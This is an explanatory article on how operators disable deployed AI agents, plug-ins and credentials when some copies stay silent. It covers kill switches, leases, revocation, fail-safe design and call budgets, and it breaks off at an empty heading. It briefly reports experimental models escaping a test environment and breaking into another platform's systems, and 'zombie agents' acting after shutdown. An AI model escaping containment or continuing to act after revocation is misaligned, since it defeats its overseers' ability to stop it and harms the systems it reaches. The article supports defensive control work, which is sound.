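# Disabling deployed AI agents and their components when not every copy confirms

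## What it means to disable a component that may not answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages or making payments. Companies run many copies of an agent on servers, laptops, phones and vehicles, and assemble each copy from parts that different suppliers maintain. When a part is faulty or an attacker takes it over, the operator has to switch it off in every copy, usually by sending an order over a network. Some copies will not reply. This raises the technical question of what the operator can conclude from a missing reply, and the policy question of whether a copy that has lost contact should keep running or stop by itself.

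Both problems are older than AI agents, but they drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Despite the bill's name, powerful AI systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains.

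Suppose a company has 10,000 installations of an agent and discovers a fault in one tool plug-in, an add-on that lets the agent use another program. The company orders every installation to disable the plug-in. Within an hour, 9,400 installations confirm and 600 stay silent. Each installation is an endpoint, meaning one deployed copy of an agent or component on any device. An endpoint is silent if no reply to the order has arrived from it, for whatever reason.

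The 9,400 confirmations are acknowledgements, which show that the order arrived but do not by themselves show that the endpoint carried it out. To establish that, the company needs evidence of enforcement, the point at which a system refuses the disabled component's requests. The company ultimately cares about effects, the changes an agent makes outside itself, such as a file written, a payment sent or a record deleted. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured agents that kept producing effects after systems had acknowledged an order to cut them off, so the company can't be sure that the component is disabled even at the 9,400 endpoints that confirmed.

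### What a missing reply can mean

Most silence probably has an ordinary cause. Microsoft's *Fix unhealthy sensors*, a help page for the company's security software, lists reasons why a device may appear inactive and warns that inactivity does not necessarily indicate a fault. The device may have gone unused for a week. Someone may have reinstalled or renamed it, in which case the console creates a new entry and keeps the old one, marked inactive. Machines that the company has deliberately taken off the service also stay on the list. Other devices are running but have impaired communications or send only part of their data.

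The figure of 600 is therefore itself unreliable. Some of those endpoints may no longer exist, and a renamed laptop may count twice, once as silent and once as confirmed. An operator has to reckon with at least these situations:

| What has happened | Can the plug-in still act? | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The device is switched off | Not until someone starts it | An order that takes hold before the plug-in loads |
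| The device has lost its connection | Yes, on anything it can reach locally | Limits set in advance, since no order can arrive |
| The company has retired or renamed the device | Not if retired; possibly under a new name | A corrected inventory, and a check on leftover credentials |
| The agent is running but cannot report | Unknown; the order may have worked | Evidence from elsewhere, such as a server's call records |
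| The order arrived and failed | Yes | A repair, because resending may fail the same way |
| Someone has tampered with the endpoint | Yes, and later replies prove little | Isolation from outside, then an investigation |

These cases all look alike to the operator. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing. It lets a server assign some states, because a crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one, and a crashed or compromised agent can't be trusted to report its own failure. Each agent declares how often it will send a short message called a heartbeat. The server marks the agent "unreachable" when the heartbeats stop, and "stalled" when the agent is alive but no longer making progress. The server can therefore tell a hung agent from one that has vanished, but it can't tell a laptop in a drawer from a laptop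 that is running the plug-in behind a broken connection, because both are unreachable.

Waiting helps with some of the 600, since machines come back on Monday morning, but continued silence is not evidence of whether a plug-in has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this principle in a protocol for withdrawing an agent's authority. The protocol returns one of three verdicts: the old authority can produce no further effects within the systems it covers, it still can, or the matter is indeterminate. Missing evidence always gives the third verdict, and a timeout never changes it to the first. By that standard, the company's status report after an hour would list 9,400 acknowledged and 600 indeterminate. The number of plug-ins that have actually stopped would still have to be established.

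### What there is to switch off

A plug-in is among the easiest parts of an agent to remove. Other parts include the model, which produces the decisions, the surrounding software, which gives the model instructions and passes on its requests, and credentials such as tokens, which let their holder use a service until they expire or someone revokes them. An agent may also have other tools, stored memory, scheduled tasks, and sub-agents, which are further agents that it has started and given work to. An operator can disable any of these parts alone. This allows a narrow repair, but stopping one part may leave others running.

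Credentials need particular care because they often sit in other companies' systems. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving every agent its own key and revoking that key on the provider's platform. Separate keys would let the company in the running example cut off the 600 silent endpoints without affecting the others, whereas revoking a shared key would cut off all of them. Will Pocknell of Insight, an IT services firm, adds that someone has to remove trust settings, such as one in Google's cloud that accepts identity tokens issued by Microsoft's Entra.

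If the plug-in wrote false records into the agent's memory, the agent may still act on them after operators disable the plug-in. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback should cover the original memory and the summaries, search indices, skills and cached plans derived from it, and that operators should quarantine this material before deleting it to preserve the evidence. The survey notes that existing experiments motivate this requirement but don't prove it.

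Work already under way is even harder to stop. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an operator makes three correct observations that suggest an agent's work has stopped, but the work continues. The agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A remote worker still picks up the queued message and turns the reservation into a real transaction. The cancellation reply showed only that some system had accepted or attempted the request, the revocation that one named token no longer worked, and the exit that one process had ended.

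Stopping an agent can trigger another task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program configured to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent under test. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the signal supports a service that must continue, a trusted replacement also has to take over before the agent stops.

When an operator withdraws a delegation, the question is which sub-agents should lose authority. A sub-agent may have two parents, and if the operator withdraws only one parent's delegation, the sub-agent still has valid authority from the other. *VERA* (2026) treats the delegations as a graph *G* and the withdrawn one as an edge *e*. The agents that should lose authority are then reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}), meaning those that a chain of delegation reached before the withdrawal but not after it. Disabling everything below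 the withdrawn delegation would also disable sub-agents that still have authority from another parent. Stopping at the boundary of a single company's systems could miss dependent sub-agents running elsewhere.

### Where the cut can fall

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear what a switch would shut off. That depends largely on the point at which the switch acts, and an operator has five to choose from.

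A cut on the endpoint removes or blocks the plug-in where it runs. It is the only cut that can stop effects that never leave the device, but it also depends the most on the endpoint receiving the order and carrying it out. Even if the endpoint does both, the agent's effects may continue. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none reliably stopped the agent's effects.

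The operator can revoke the plug-in's token or key at the credential issuer, without any message having to reach the endpoint. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has built a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Zhu and Wang write that revocation can miss credentials derived from the revoked one, permissions that a server has cached, and work that another system has already accepted.

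A gateway is a server between an agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call. Operators can tell a handful of gateways to refuse calls instead of contacting thousands of endpoints, which leaves far fewer replies to wait for. But this blocks only the calls that pass through the gateways, and a gateway may also fail to reply. Liu and colleagues state that where messages have no guaranteed delivery time, no protocol can force new information into a gateway it cannot reach.

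The service that receives the agent's requests, such as a bank or a database, can refuse them regardless of the state of the components before it. This is the last point at which a request can be stopped before it takes effect. Refusal here may also take the most work to arrange, because an agent can use dozens of services and the operator may own none of them.

Finally, the model host, the company whose servers run the model, can stop answering requests. This works quickly but can cut off more users than intended. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the order in practice led to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A cutoff at the host also does not stop models that run on the user's device. Charlotte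 Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI now sits on phones, laptops and networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

How the company should cut off the plug-in at the 600 silent endpoints depends on what the plug-in does. If it issues refunds through a billing service, revoking its token or having the billing service refuse its requests stops most of the harm, and the company can tolerate not knowing what the silent endpoints are doing. If it deletes files on the local disk, the company can stop it only at the endpoint, so it needs to know whether each silent endpoint has disabled the plug-in.

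### Disabling, revoking, withdrawing, recalling

People use the words disable, revoke, withdraw and recall loosely. Disabling a component stops it from functioning. Revoking ends a permission, credential or approval early, so the component may keep running but have its requests refused. The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall in *Article 3*. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain off the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers, the organisations using them, already have, and is any measure meant to return those systems to the provider, take them out of service or disable their use. Both definitions depend on the aim of the measure, so an order to disable the company's whole agent could count as a recall even if 600 endpoints have not answered.

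*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal authority into agents' software, notes that at common law revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not its apparent authority, on which outsiders may rely. A company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. If one of the 600 later buys something from such a supplier, the company may have to pay.

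### What a component does when it cannot check

An operator can also decide in advance what a component will do when it cannot check whether it still has permission. A fail-open component continues, and a fail-closed one stops. A fail-safe default is a broader design rule under which a component may act only if it can show that it has permission.

The rule comes from a 1975 tutorial on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wrote that E. Glaser had suggested it in 1965. They advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Designers of a large system will think some cases through badly, and refusing access is safer when nobody has considered a case. Mistakes are also easier to detect. When a mechanism that grants permission goes wrong, it tends to refuse access, and people quickly notice that something they need has stopped working. A faulty mechanism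 that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

A disabling order works by exclusion. Every endpoint runs the plug-in by default, so those that never receive the order keep running it. The alternative is a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless the issuer renews it. An endpoint that doesn't respond would then lose the plug-in without having to receive an order.

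"Safe" is ambiguous here. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *fail safe* as ending functions in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, though it may still compromise security. A system that is *fail secure* keeps its secure state, though damage may follow. Saltzer and Schroeder's default is closer to fail secure. They were writing about access to stored information, where a wrong refusal is mostly a nuisance, whereas a vehicle that refuses to act may be a hazard.

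On 12 June 2025, a failure in the software that checks policies and quotas at Google disrupted Gmail, Drive and Calendar, along with outside services such as Spotify. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that an invalid automated update and missing error handling sent that software into a crash loop. In its incident report, which the booking-software company Ventrata reposted, Google committed to redesigning the software to fail open, so that requests would go through even when a check failed.

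One side of the present dispute wants components to stop unless someone renews them. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes "zombie agents" that keep acting for minutes to hours after their operator has shut them down, and proposes credentials that lapse when heartbeats stop. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Axios reports that OpenAI has adopted a related rule for its own staff. When monitoring flags an agent, responders must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

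Others worry more about the stoppages than about a slow recall. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch triggered too aggressively, or without clear standards, could cause disruption and economic harm because so many businesses rely on models in their daily work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicts that officials would be more likely to misuse a mandated switch than to stop an emergency with it. A company that renews its own plug-ins could fully accept Thierer's objection, which is about who holds the switch, but Barlet's applies to any design that stops things.

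Part of the disagreement is about how much has to stop. NIST's term *fail soft* means ending only the affected, non-essential functions, as when an operator disables one plug-in. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could also order a company to disable a single capability or return to an earlier version before anyone shut a model down. Such options make stopping less disruptive, which favours the first side.

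The rest depends on rates and consequences that differ from one component to the next. Suppose each of the 10,000 endpoints loses contact once a month, for an innocent reason and for longer than its permission lasts. A rule of stopping by default then causes over 300 needless stoppages a day to protect against 600 doubtful endpoints on the rare day of a disabling order. Many of those stoppages would do no harm, because the machine is switched off anyway. Longer permissions would reduce the number of stoppages but let a faulty plug-in run longer. But if the issuer of the permissions fails for long enough, all 10,000 endpoints stop together, including those that were working properly.

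## What theory says can be known and guaranteed without replies

The company would have little need for expiring permissions if it could find out what its 600 silent endpoints were doing. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for databases and file servers. They have proved that no exchange of messages over an ordinary network can always determine what a silent endpoint is doing, but they have also found some guarantees that don't require a reply.

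*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) says that a computer knows a fact if the fact holds in every course of events that fits what the computer has observed so far. By this definition, the company does not know whether the plug-in at a silent endpoint is running or has stopped, since both fit the missing reply. Sending the order again resolves this uncertainty only if a reply eventually comes back.

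### Two generals and a messenger

The best-known result about unreliable links is the Two Generals problem, which Jim Gray made famous in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may be captured. In this scenario, the messenger happens to get through every time.

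General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "attack at dawn". B receives it, but A doesn't know that, and won't attack when the message may have been lost. So B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B has the plan. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. B now needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. A sends one, but can't tell whether it arrived either.

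Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose the generals had a method that worked after some number of delivered messages. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. Since the method guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack too, with or without that message. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the method works with one message fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then B has never heard of the plan and has no reason to attack, so no such method can exist.

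Halpern and Moses show that two generals can guarantee a joint attack only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. When messages can fail, they cannot create common knowledge that would not have arisen without them, so the generals cannot be certain of attacking together. Even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no method can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. If a high probability is enough, the generals can improve their odds, for instance by sending a hundred messengers.

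Disabling a plug-in is easier than coordinating an attack, because one endpoint can safely stop before the others do. The company needs to know that the endpoint has disabled the plug-in, but the endpoint doesn't need to know whether its reply arrived. A single reply can therefore be enough, as long as it confirms that the endpoint disabled the plug-in and not just that it received the command. Liu and colleagues prove a related limit on what evidence of delivery can establish about agents.

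The generals' problem applies again when two events must happen together. Suppose the company wants to move refunds from the faulty plug-in to a replacement, with exactly one of them working at any time. If the replacement waits for the old plug-in to confirm that it has stopped, and that confirmation is lost, customers receive no refunds. If the replacement starts without confirmation, both plug-ins may pay the same customer. Further acknowledgements can't rule out both errors, so the company has to choose which one to risk.

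### Silent or slow

On a network without time limits, no wait is long enough to guarantee agreement. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that every protocol for getting a group of computers to agree on a single yes or no might never finish if one of them may fail. They assumed that messages do get through but set no limit on how long a message or a calculation may take.

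The difficulty is that a computer that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow. If the others wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may still be working and have acted on a different decision. The proof does not rule out protocols that nearly always finish, and many databases depend on them. The company can use a timeout to decide when to stop waiting, but not to determine whether a silent copy has stopped.

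If the network has known time limits, silence can prove that an endpoint has failed. For example, if every message arrives within a minute and every working endpoint replies within a minute of receiving one, an endpoint that is still silent after three minutes must have failed. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) explains that silence can also convey information when there is a shared clock. The company could tell each endpoint to report at noon only if the plug-in is still running. A missing report would then mean that the plug-in has stopped or that the endpoint crashed before it could report.

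*Silence* (2018) accounts for possible crashes with a "silent choir", a group too large for every member to have crashed. Suppose three monitoring programs are each set to report if the plug-in is running, and at most two of them can fail. If all three are silent, at least one is working and has nothing to report. But this reasoning holds only if the network doesn't lose messages. If a laptop loses its only connection, all three monitors on it go silent, whether or not the plug-in is running.

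A time limit on message delivery doesn't by itself give both sides certainty. Halpern and Moses describe a sender and a receiver on a link where a message takes either no time or exactly *ε* seconds. The sender must wait *ε* seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message. Because the receiver doesn't know when the message was sent, each further level of "knows that the other knows" takes another *ε* seconds, so the two never reach common knowledge.

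If the clocks roughly agree, the sender can get round this by writing the time into the message. Suppose delivery takes up to a minute and the clocks differ by up to two seconds. The company sends an order marked 12:00:00, to be carried out at 12:01:02. Every endpoint has the order by then and acts when its own clock shows that time, so they all act within about two seconds of one another. Halpern and Moses call this "timestamped common knowledge" and regard it as the more useful notion for many real systems. It works for servers in a data centre but not for a laptop in a drawer, because there is no limit on how long the order may take to reach the laptop.

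Most real networks usually deliver messages promptly but are occasionally very slow. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer called this middle case partial synchrony in a 1988 paper, which is listed in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of work by Lynch and collaborators. Protocols for such networks are usually designed never to give a wrong answer, however late the messages are, and to finish once delays return to normal. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) divides its guarantees for AI agents in the same way. Refusing an agent that has no current permission requires no delivery deadline, but giving authority to a new version of the agent requires messages to arrive eventually. A late message could therefore delay the plug-in's work but could not prolong its authority.

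Halpern and Moses also mention an exception to their result, which matters more to the company than any message it could send. If all the computers share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any messages. So a rule that the company installs in advance, and that the clock triggers, can take effect at an endpoint the company cannot reach.

### Waiting for a clock instead of a reply

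A lease is a rule of this kind. Gray and Cheriton designed it in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. The server must not change a file while some computer still relies on the old version, but if it has to ask every computer first, one crashed machine can hold up the change indefinitely. The server therefore hands out each copy with a lease of, say, 10 seconds. The computer may use its copy without asking during that time, and afterwards it has to renew the lease. Before changing a file, the server asks the leaseholders for approval. If one of them doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease has run out and then makes the change.

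In the running example, the lease is the plug-in's permission to run, and the change is the decision to disable it. The company stops renewing the leases. Endpoints that answer may stop at once, and the company can count on the others to have stopped by the time their leases end. The length of the lease sets the exposure window, which is the longest time a revoked component can keep acting after the decision to disable it.

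The two sides don't measure the lease identically, because the message takes time to arrive and clocks disagree. Gray and Cheriton calculate the term that the leaseholder can actually use as

*c* = max(0, *s* − (*p* + 2*q*) − *ε*)

Here *s* is the term the server grants, *p* is the message's travel time, *q* is each computer's processing time, and *ε* is an allowance for clock error. (The letters are simplified from the original.) With a 60-second lease, one second of travel, half a second of processing at each end and a two-second clock allowance, the endpoint can use the plug-in for *c* = 60 − (1 + 2 × 0.5) − 2 = 56 seconds. If the allowance is larger than the lease, *c* is zero and the lease is useless.

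The issuer can also add the clock allowance to its own waiting time. Suppose each lease carries an expiry time and endpoints use the lease until the last second. If the company renewed a 60-second lease 20 seconds before deciding to disable the plug-in, it waits for the remaining 40 seconds and then 2 more for clock error. After those 42 seconds, it can treat the permission as expired at all 600 endpoints that have not replied.

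This guarantee depends on the clocks. If the issuer's clock runs fast or the endpoint's clock runs slow, the issuer may conclude that a lease has ended while the endpoint is still using it. For example, a timer that stops while a laptop is asleep can leave time on the lease when the laptop wakes up days later. Errors in the other direction only cause extra renewals. Gray and Cheriton point out that the clocks needn't show the same time as long as their drift has a known limit, because the issuer can then state the lease as a duration. The safety margin has to grow with the length of the lease, though, because a clock that runs one per cent slow adds less than a second to a one-minute lease and 36 seconds to a one-hour lease.

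A server that crashes and forgets which leases it granted can also break the guarantee, because after restarting it may approve a change while old leases are still running. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is for the server to remember only the longest term it has granted and to wait that long after a restart before approving changes. They exclude endpoints that disobey the rules. An attacker who controls an endpoint can ignore an expiry date stored there, but can't make a billing service accept an expired token, because the service checks the date against its own clock. The lease therefore holds for a plug-in that issues refunds, even at a compromised endpoint, but holds for one that deletes local files only if the software that checks the lease is intact.

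Gray and Cheriton also describe a variant for files that many machines read but that rarely change, such as standard commands and program libraries. The server regularly sends all machines a single message that extends their leases. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for existing leases to expire. It doesn't need to contact each machine, handle a flood of replies or keep a list of who holds a lease. The wait is often no longer than under the ordinary method, because at least one of many machines is likely to be unreachable, and the server would have to wait for its lease to expire anyway. A company with 10,000 endpoints is also likely to have at least one it can't reach. Asking each endpoint for confirmation may still help find faults, but it won't shorten the time until the last permission ends.

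Short leases need more renewals, and Gray and Cheriton calculated the resulting traffic for an experimental system called V. With a 10-second lease, the traffic for keeping copies up to date was a tenth of what it would be if computers checked at every use. Total server traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire, so longer terms would have saved little. These figures came from a recording of one computer rebuilding one program, which is weak evidence about a fleet of AI agents, but the pattern should carry over to agents that use a permission many times between renewals. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues later tested "volume leases", which let many items share a short lease. On a record of web traffic, these cut the messages at the servers by 40% compared with ordinary leases.

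The designers of the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, made the opposite choice. Its server notified computers when a file changed, but made the change even if it couldn't reach one of them. The unreachable computer could keep working with the old file. To limit the use of outdated data, each computer checked with the server every ten minutes. With a lease, the data are never outdated, but a computer that loses contact for longer than the term can no longer use its copy.

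### How a deleted item comes back

An expired lease stops a component but doesn't remove it. If a company deletes a plug-in from its catalogue of approved tools, a laptop that was offline at the time still has the old catalogue and may restore the plug-in when it reconnects.

Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, faced this problem at Xerox, where several hundred servers held copies of a directory of names and addresses. Each server regularly picked another at random, compared copies and resolved any differences. With this method, a change eventually reaches every server that keeps taking part, and nobody has to collect replies. The expected number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, and for 10,000 servers it is about 22 plus a constant. The formula doesn't limit how long a change takes to reach a server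 that is switched off.

Additions and corrections spread well by this method, but deletions don't. Suppose one server deletes an entry and then compares its data with that of a server that still has the entry. The procedure treats the entry as an update the first server missed and copies it back. Demers and colleagues call this resurrection. They prevent it by replacing the deleted entry with a death certificate, a dated record of the deletion that spreads like any other entry. When the procedure compares a certificate with an older copy of the entry, it deletes the copy.

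Certificates take up space, so the servers eventually have to discard them. It would be safe to discard a certificate after every server has received it, but Demers and colleagues found that in a network of several hundred servers, some server was quite likely to be down or unreachable for hours or even days. If a server failed permanently, the others would have to keep the certificate until someone formally removed that server from the network. A simpler rule is to keep every certificate for a fixed time, such as 30 days, but this is unsafe if a server is unreachable for longer than that.

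Suppose the company follows the 30-day rule and one of the 600 laptops spends six weeks in a drawer. When the laptop comes back, its catalogue still lists the plug-in. The other machines no longer list the plug-in or hold the certificate that would cancel it. They treat the laptop's entry as new and copy it, and within a few rounds the plug-in is back in catalogues across the company.

To extend the period, Demers and colleagues let most servers discard a certificate after a first deadline, while a few randomly chosen servers keep a dormant copy for much longer. When a dormant copy meets the old entry, it is reactivated and spreads again. With 300 servers, cutting the general period from 30 days to 15 frees enough space for four servers to keep the certificate for another 1,125 days, or about three years. By the time half of all servers have failed permanently, the chance that all four servers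 with dormant copies are among them is 1 in 16. If ten servers keep copies, the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

A revived certificate must keep its original date. Suppose the company disabled the plug-in in March and reinstated a repaired version in April, and the laptop returns in June with the disabled version. A certificate dated June would delete the repaired version as well. Demers and colleagues therefore give each certificate two dates. The deletion date determines which entries it cancels, and the latest revival date determines how long it keeps spreading.

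The method still fails if the network grows until a certificate takes longer to reach every node than the first deadline allows. Old entries then keep reactivating dormant certificates, the extra traffic slows the network, and more certificates miss the deadline. Even when the method works, a returning entry remains until a certificate reaches it. This delay hardly matters for an outdated address, but a plug-in that deletes files can do damage before the certificate arrives. A returning endpoint should therefore receive the current list of disabled components before it loads any of them.

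Permissions can come back in the same way. In a case Zhu and Wang describe, a descendant of an agent is offline when the agent is revoked and later presents a permission it had stored. Restoring an old version of an agent can also bring back an identifier that the operator has withdrawn. In their design, a restored agent gets a new serial number and needs a new permission, even if its code is identical to the old version's. Before allowing an effect, a checkpoint outside the agent checks the agent's whole ancestry against the record of revocations. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 cases of a test they wrote themselves. The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the checkpoint.

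If each endpoint needs a current lease to run the plug-in, the laptop that returns after six weeks has an expired lease, and the plug-in stays off even if its entry spreads through the catalogue again. The company must still make sure the server issuing the leases doesn't take its list of approved plug-ins from that catalogue.

### How many calls a silent agent can still make

A lease limits how long a disabled component can keep working, but a fast agent can do a great deal in a minute. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, therefore counts calls, the requests an agent sends to other programs. If a token keeps working for 60 seconds after it is revoked, a person using a website at perhaps one request a second could make about 60 unauthorised requests. An agent sending 10,000 requests a second could make 600,000.

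For an agent that makes *v* calls per unit of time, Parakhin gives the maximum number of calls after revocation under each of four methods. A simulation then applies each method to a single agent that synchronises sales records and makes 100 calls per tick, an abstract unit of time.

| Method | Most calls after revocation | Simulated result | If the endpoint is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer sends out the revocation at once | *v* × delay | 100 × 5 = 500 | No limit, because the delay has none |
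| The agent checks for revocations at intervals | *v* × (delay + interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 | The limit holds only if a failed check stops the agent |
| The token expires | *v* × lifetime | 100 × 60 = 6,000 | The limit holds |
| The token covers a fixed number of calls, *n* | *n* | 50 | The limit holds |

The last column follows from the results on lost messages. In the simulation, sending out the revocation beats the expiring token because the message always arrives after five ticks, but nobody can estimate the delay for the company's 600 silent endpoints. Parakhin acknowledges that if the issuer requires a reply from every agent, a single offline agent makes the process hang or leaves the agent's access open.

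The fixed budget lets an agent make *n* calls before it has to ask the issuer for a new token. If the issuer revokes the agent's permission after *k* of those calls, the agent has *n* − *k* left, which can't be more than *n*, however fast it runs.

Ten runs of each method produced exactly the same numbers, as expected, because the simulated agent makes exactly 100 calls per tick and the program multiplies the same quantities as the formulas. The simulation confirms that the program matches the formulas, but it isn't evidence from the field. It also uses a delay of five ticks when the issuer sends out the revocation, but one tick when the agent checks at intervals. With a delay of five ticks, the second formula would have given 2,800.

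The ranking changes in Parakhin's other scenarios. In a simulated bank, ten slower agents made an average of 15 unauthorised calls when the issuer sent out the revocation, 30 with expiring tokens and 32 with budgets of 60 calls. The tokens did well partly because they had only 20 of their 120 ticks left when the revocation came. In a scenario with misbehaving agents, expiring tokens allowed 184 times as many unauthorised calls as budgets did, mainly because the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so none could expire.

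For the company, the useful limit combines an expiry time with a budget. If *N* endpoints are silent, each makes *v* calls per unit of time, and each holds one token with lifetime *T* and budget *n*, the silent endpoints together can make at most

*N* × min(*vT*, *n*)

calls after the company stops renewing. Suppose each of the 600 agents makes 2 calls a minute. A 60-minute token then allows 120 calls per agent and 72,000 in all. If permission lapses after 40 seconds, as it might with a credential tied to a frequent heartbeat, the total is about 800. Adding a 50-call budget to the 60-minute token brings 72,000 down to 30,000. The budget is then the tighter limit for that token, but the short lifetime does far better.

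At 100 calls a second, the order reverses:

| Permission | 600 agents at 2 calls a minute | 600 agents at 100 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 72,000 | 216,000,000 |
| 40-second window | about 800 | 2,400,000 |
| 60-minute token with a 50-call budget | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 40-second window with a 50-call budget | about 800 | 30,000 |

A budget of *n* calls is a tighter limit than a time window of length *T* once an agent makes more than *n*/*T* calls per unit of time. With 50 calls and a 40-second window, the crossover is at 1.25 calls a second. Parakhin recommends against giving tokens limited only by time to agents that make more than about 10 calls a second. That threshold does not follow from the formulas, since the crossover depends on *n* and *T*.

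These totals assume that all 600 agents are running and that each renewed its token just before the decision. If renewals are spread evenly over the hour, the average 60-minute token has half its life left, and the total of 72,000 falls to about 36,000. The figure of 800 is an average, because an agent that makes a call every 30 seconds makes either one or two calls in a 40-second window. The strict maximum is 1,200.

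Copies of an agent can also exceed its budget if each one inherits the full amount. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent with a limit of 100 units that produces two successors, which can then spend 200 between them. To prevent this, a service outside the agent has to keep a single count for all the copies. The same service has to count the calls if an attacker may control the endpoint. An agent with several tokens has several budgets, because Parakhin's limit applies to each permission separately.

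The number of calls also doesn't measure the harm, because a compromised agent could use its 50 calls for the 50 most damaging requests available to it. Parakhin leaves that problem open. Revocation can't erase what an agent has learned either, so an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents after its token stops working.

Tighter limits also stop healthy agents sooner when they lose their connection. A disconnected endpoint can keep working for up to an hour with the 60-minute token and up to 40 seconds with the short window. With a budget of 50 calls, it can work for 25 minutes at 2 calls a minute, but for only half a second at 100 calls a second. At the faster rate, any brief network fault would interrupt its work, and the company's 10,000 endpoints would need 20,000 renewals a second, compared with about 250 for the 40-second window and about three for the 60-minute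 token. Raising the budget to 5,000 calls would let each fast agent work for 50 seconds without contact and reduce renewals to 200 a second, but the 600 silent agents could then make up to 3 million calls.

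## Published procedures for rolling out a disabling order

Leases and call budgets help only if the company issued them before the fault appeared. Otherwise the company has to send an order to disable the plug-in, and even with leases it may want the plug-in to stop before they run out. Much of the published experience with such orders comes from makers of operating systems and security software, who routinely change settings on millions of machines.

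### Getting the order to the endpoint

With push delivery, the operator's server sends the order to every endpoint as soon as someone decides to act. TechTarget's guide to AI kill switches recommends push because polling can be considerably slower. If an endpoint doesn't respond, the server must keep the order and resend it, and an endpoint that reconnects after the server has stopped resending won't receive the order.

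Liu and colleagues tested revocation with Keycloak, a program that manages logins. Keycloak pushed a revocation to two receivers, each of which served one gateway. Receiver A passed it on, and its gateway refused all 225 test requests. Receiver B was set up to acknowledge the revocation but withhold it from its gateway, which allowed all 225. Keycloak correctly recorded the message as delivered, so nothing prompted it to resend.

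With polling, the endpoint checks for orders at regular intervals. A stored laptop can check as soon as it starts, even if the operator has forgotten that it exists, but it keeps its old settings until then. When Liu and colleagues set receiver B to poll, its gateway allowed requests until the poll and refused all 225 after it. Polling would not have repaired the earlier failure, though, because Keycloak no longer held the acknowledged message as pending. A safer design returns the full current list of disabled components at every poll, so that an endpoint that lost an order receives it at the next one.

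In peer-to-peer forwarding, endpoints pass the order to one another, much as the Xerox servers spread changes to their directory. The order can reach a laptop that has lost its internet connection but is still on the office network, though not one that is switched off. The operator learns the result only if the peers also carry replies back. Each endpoint has to check the operator's signature on the order, or an attacker who controls one endpoint could disable the whole fleet.

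### What the order changes

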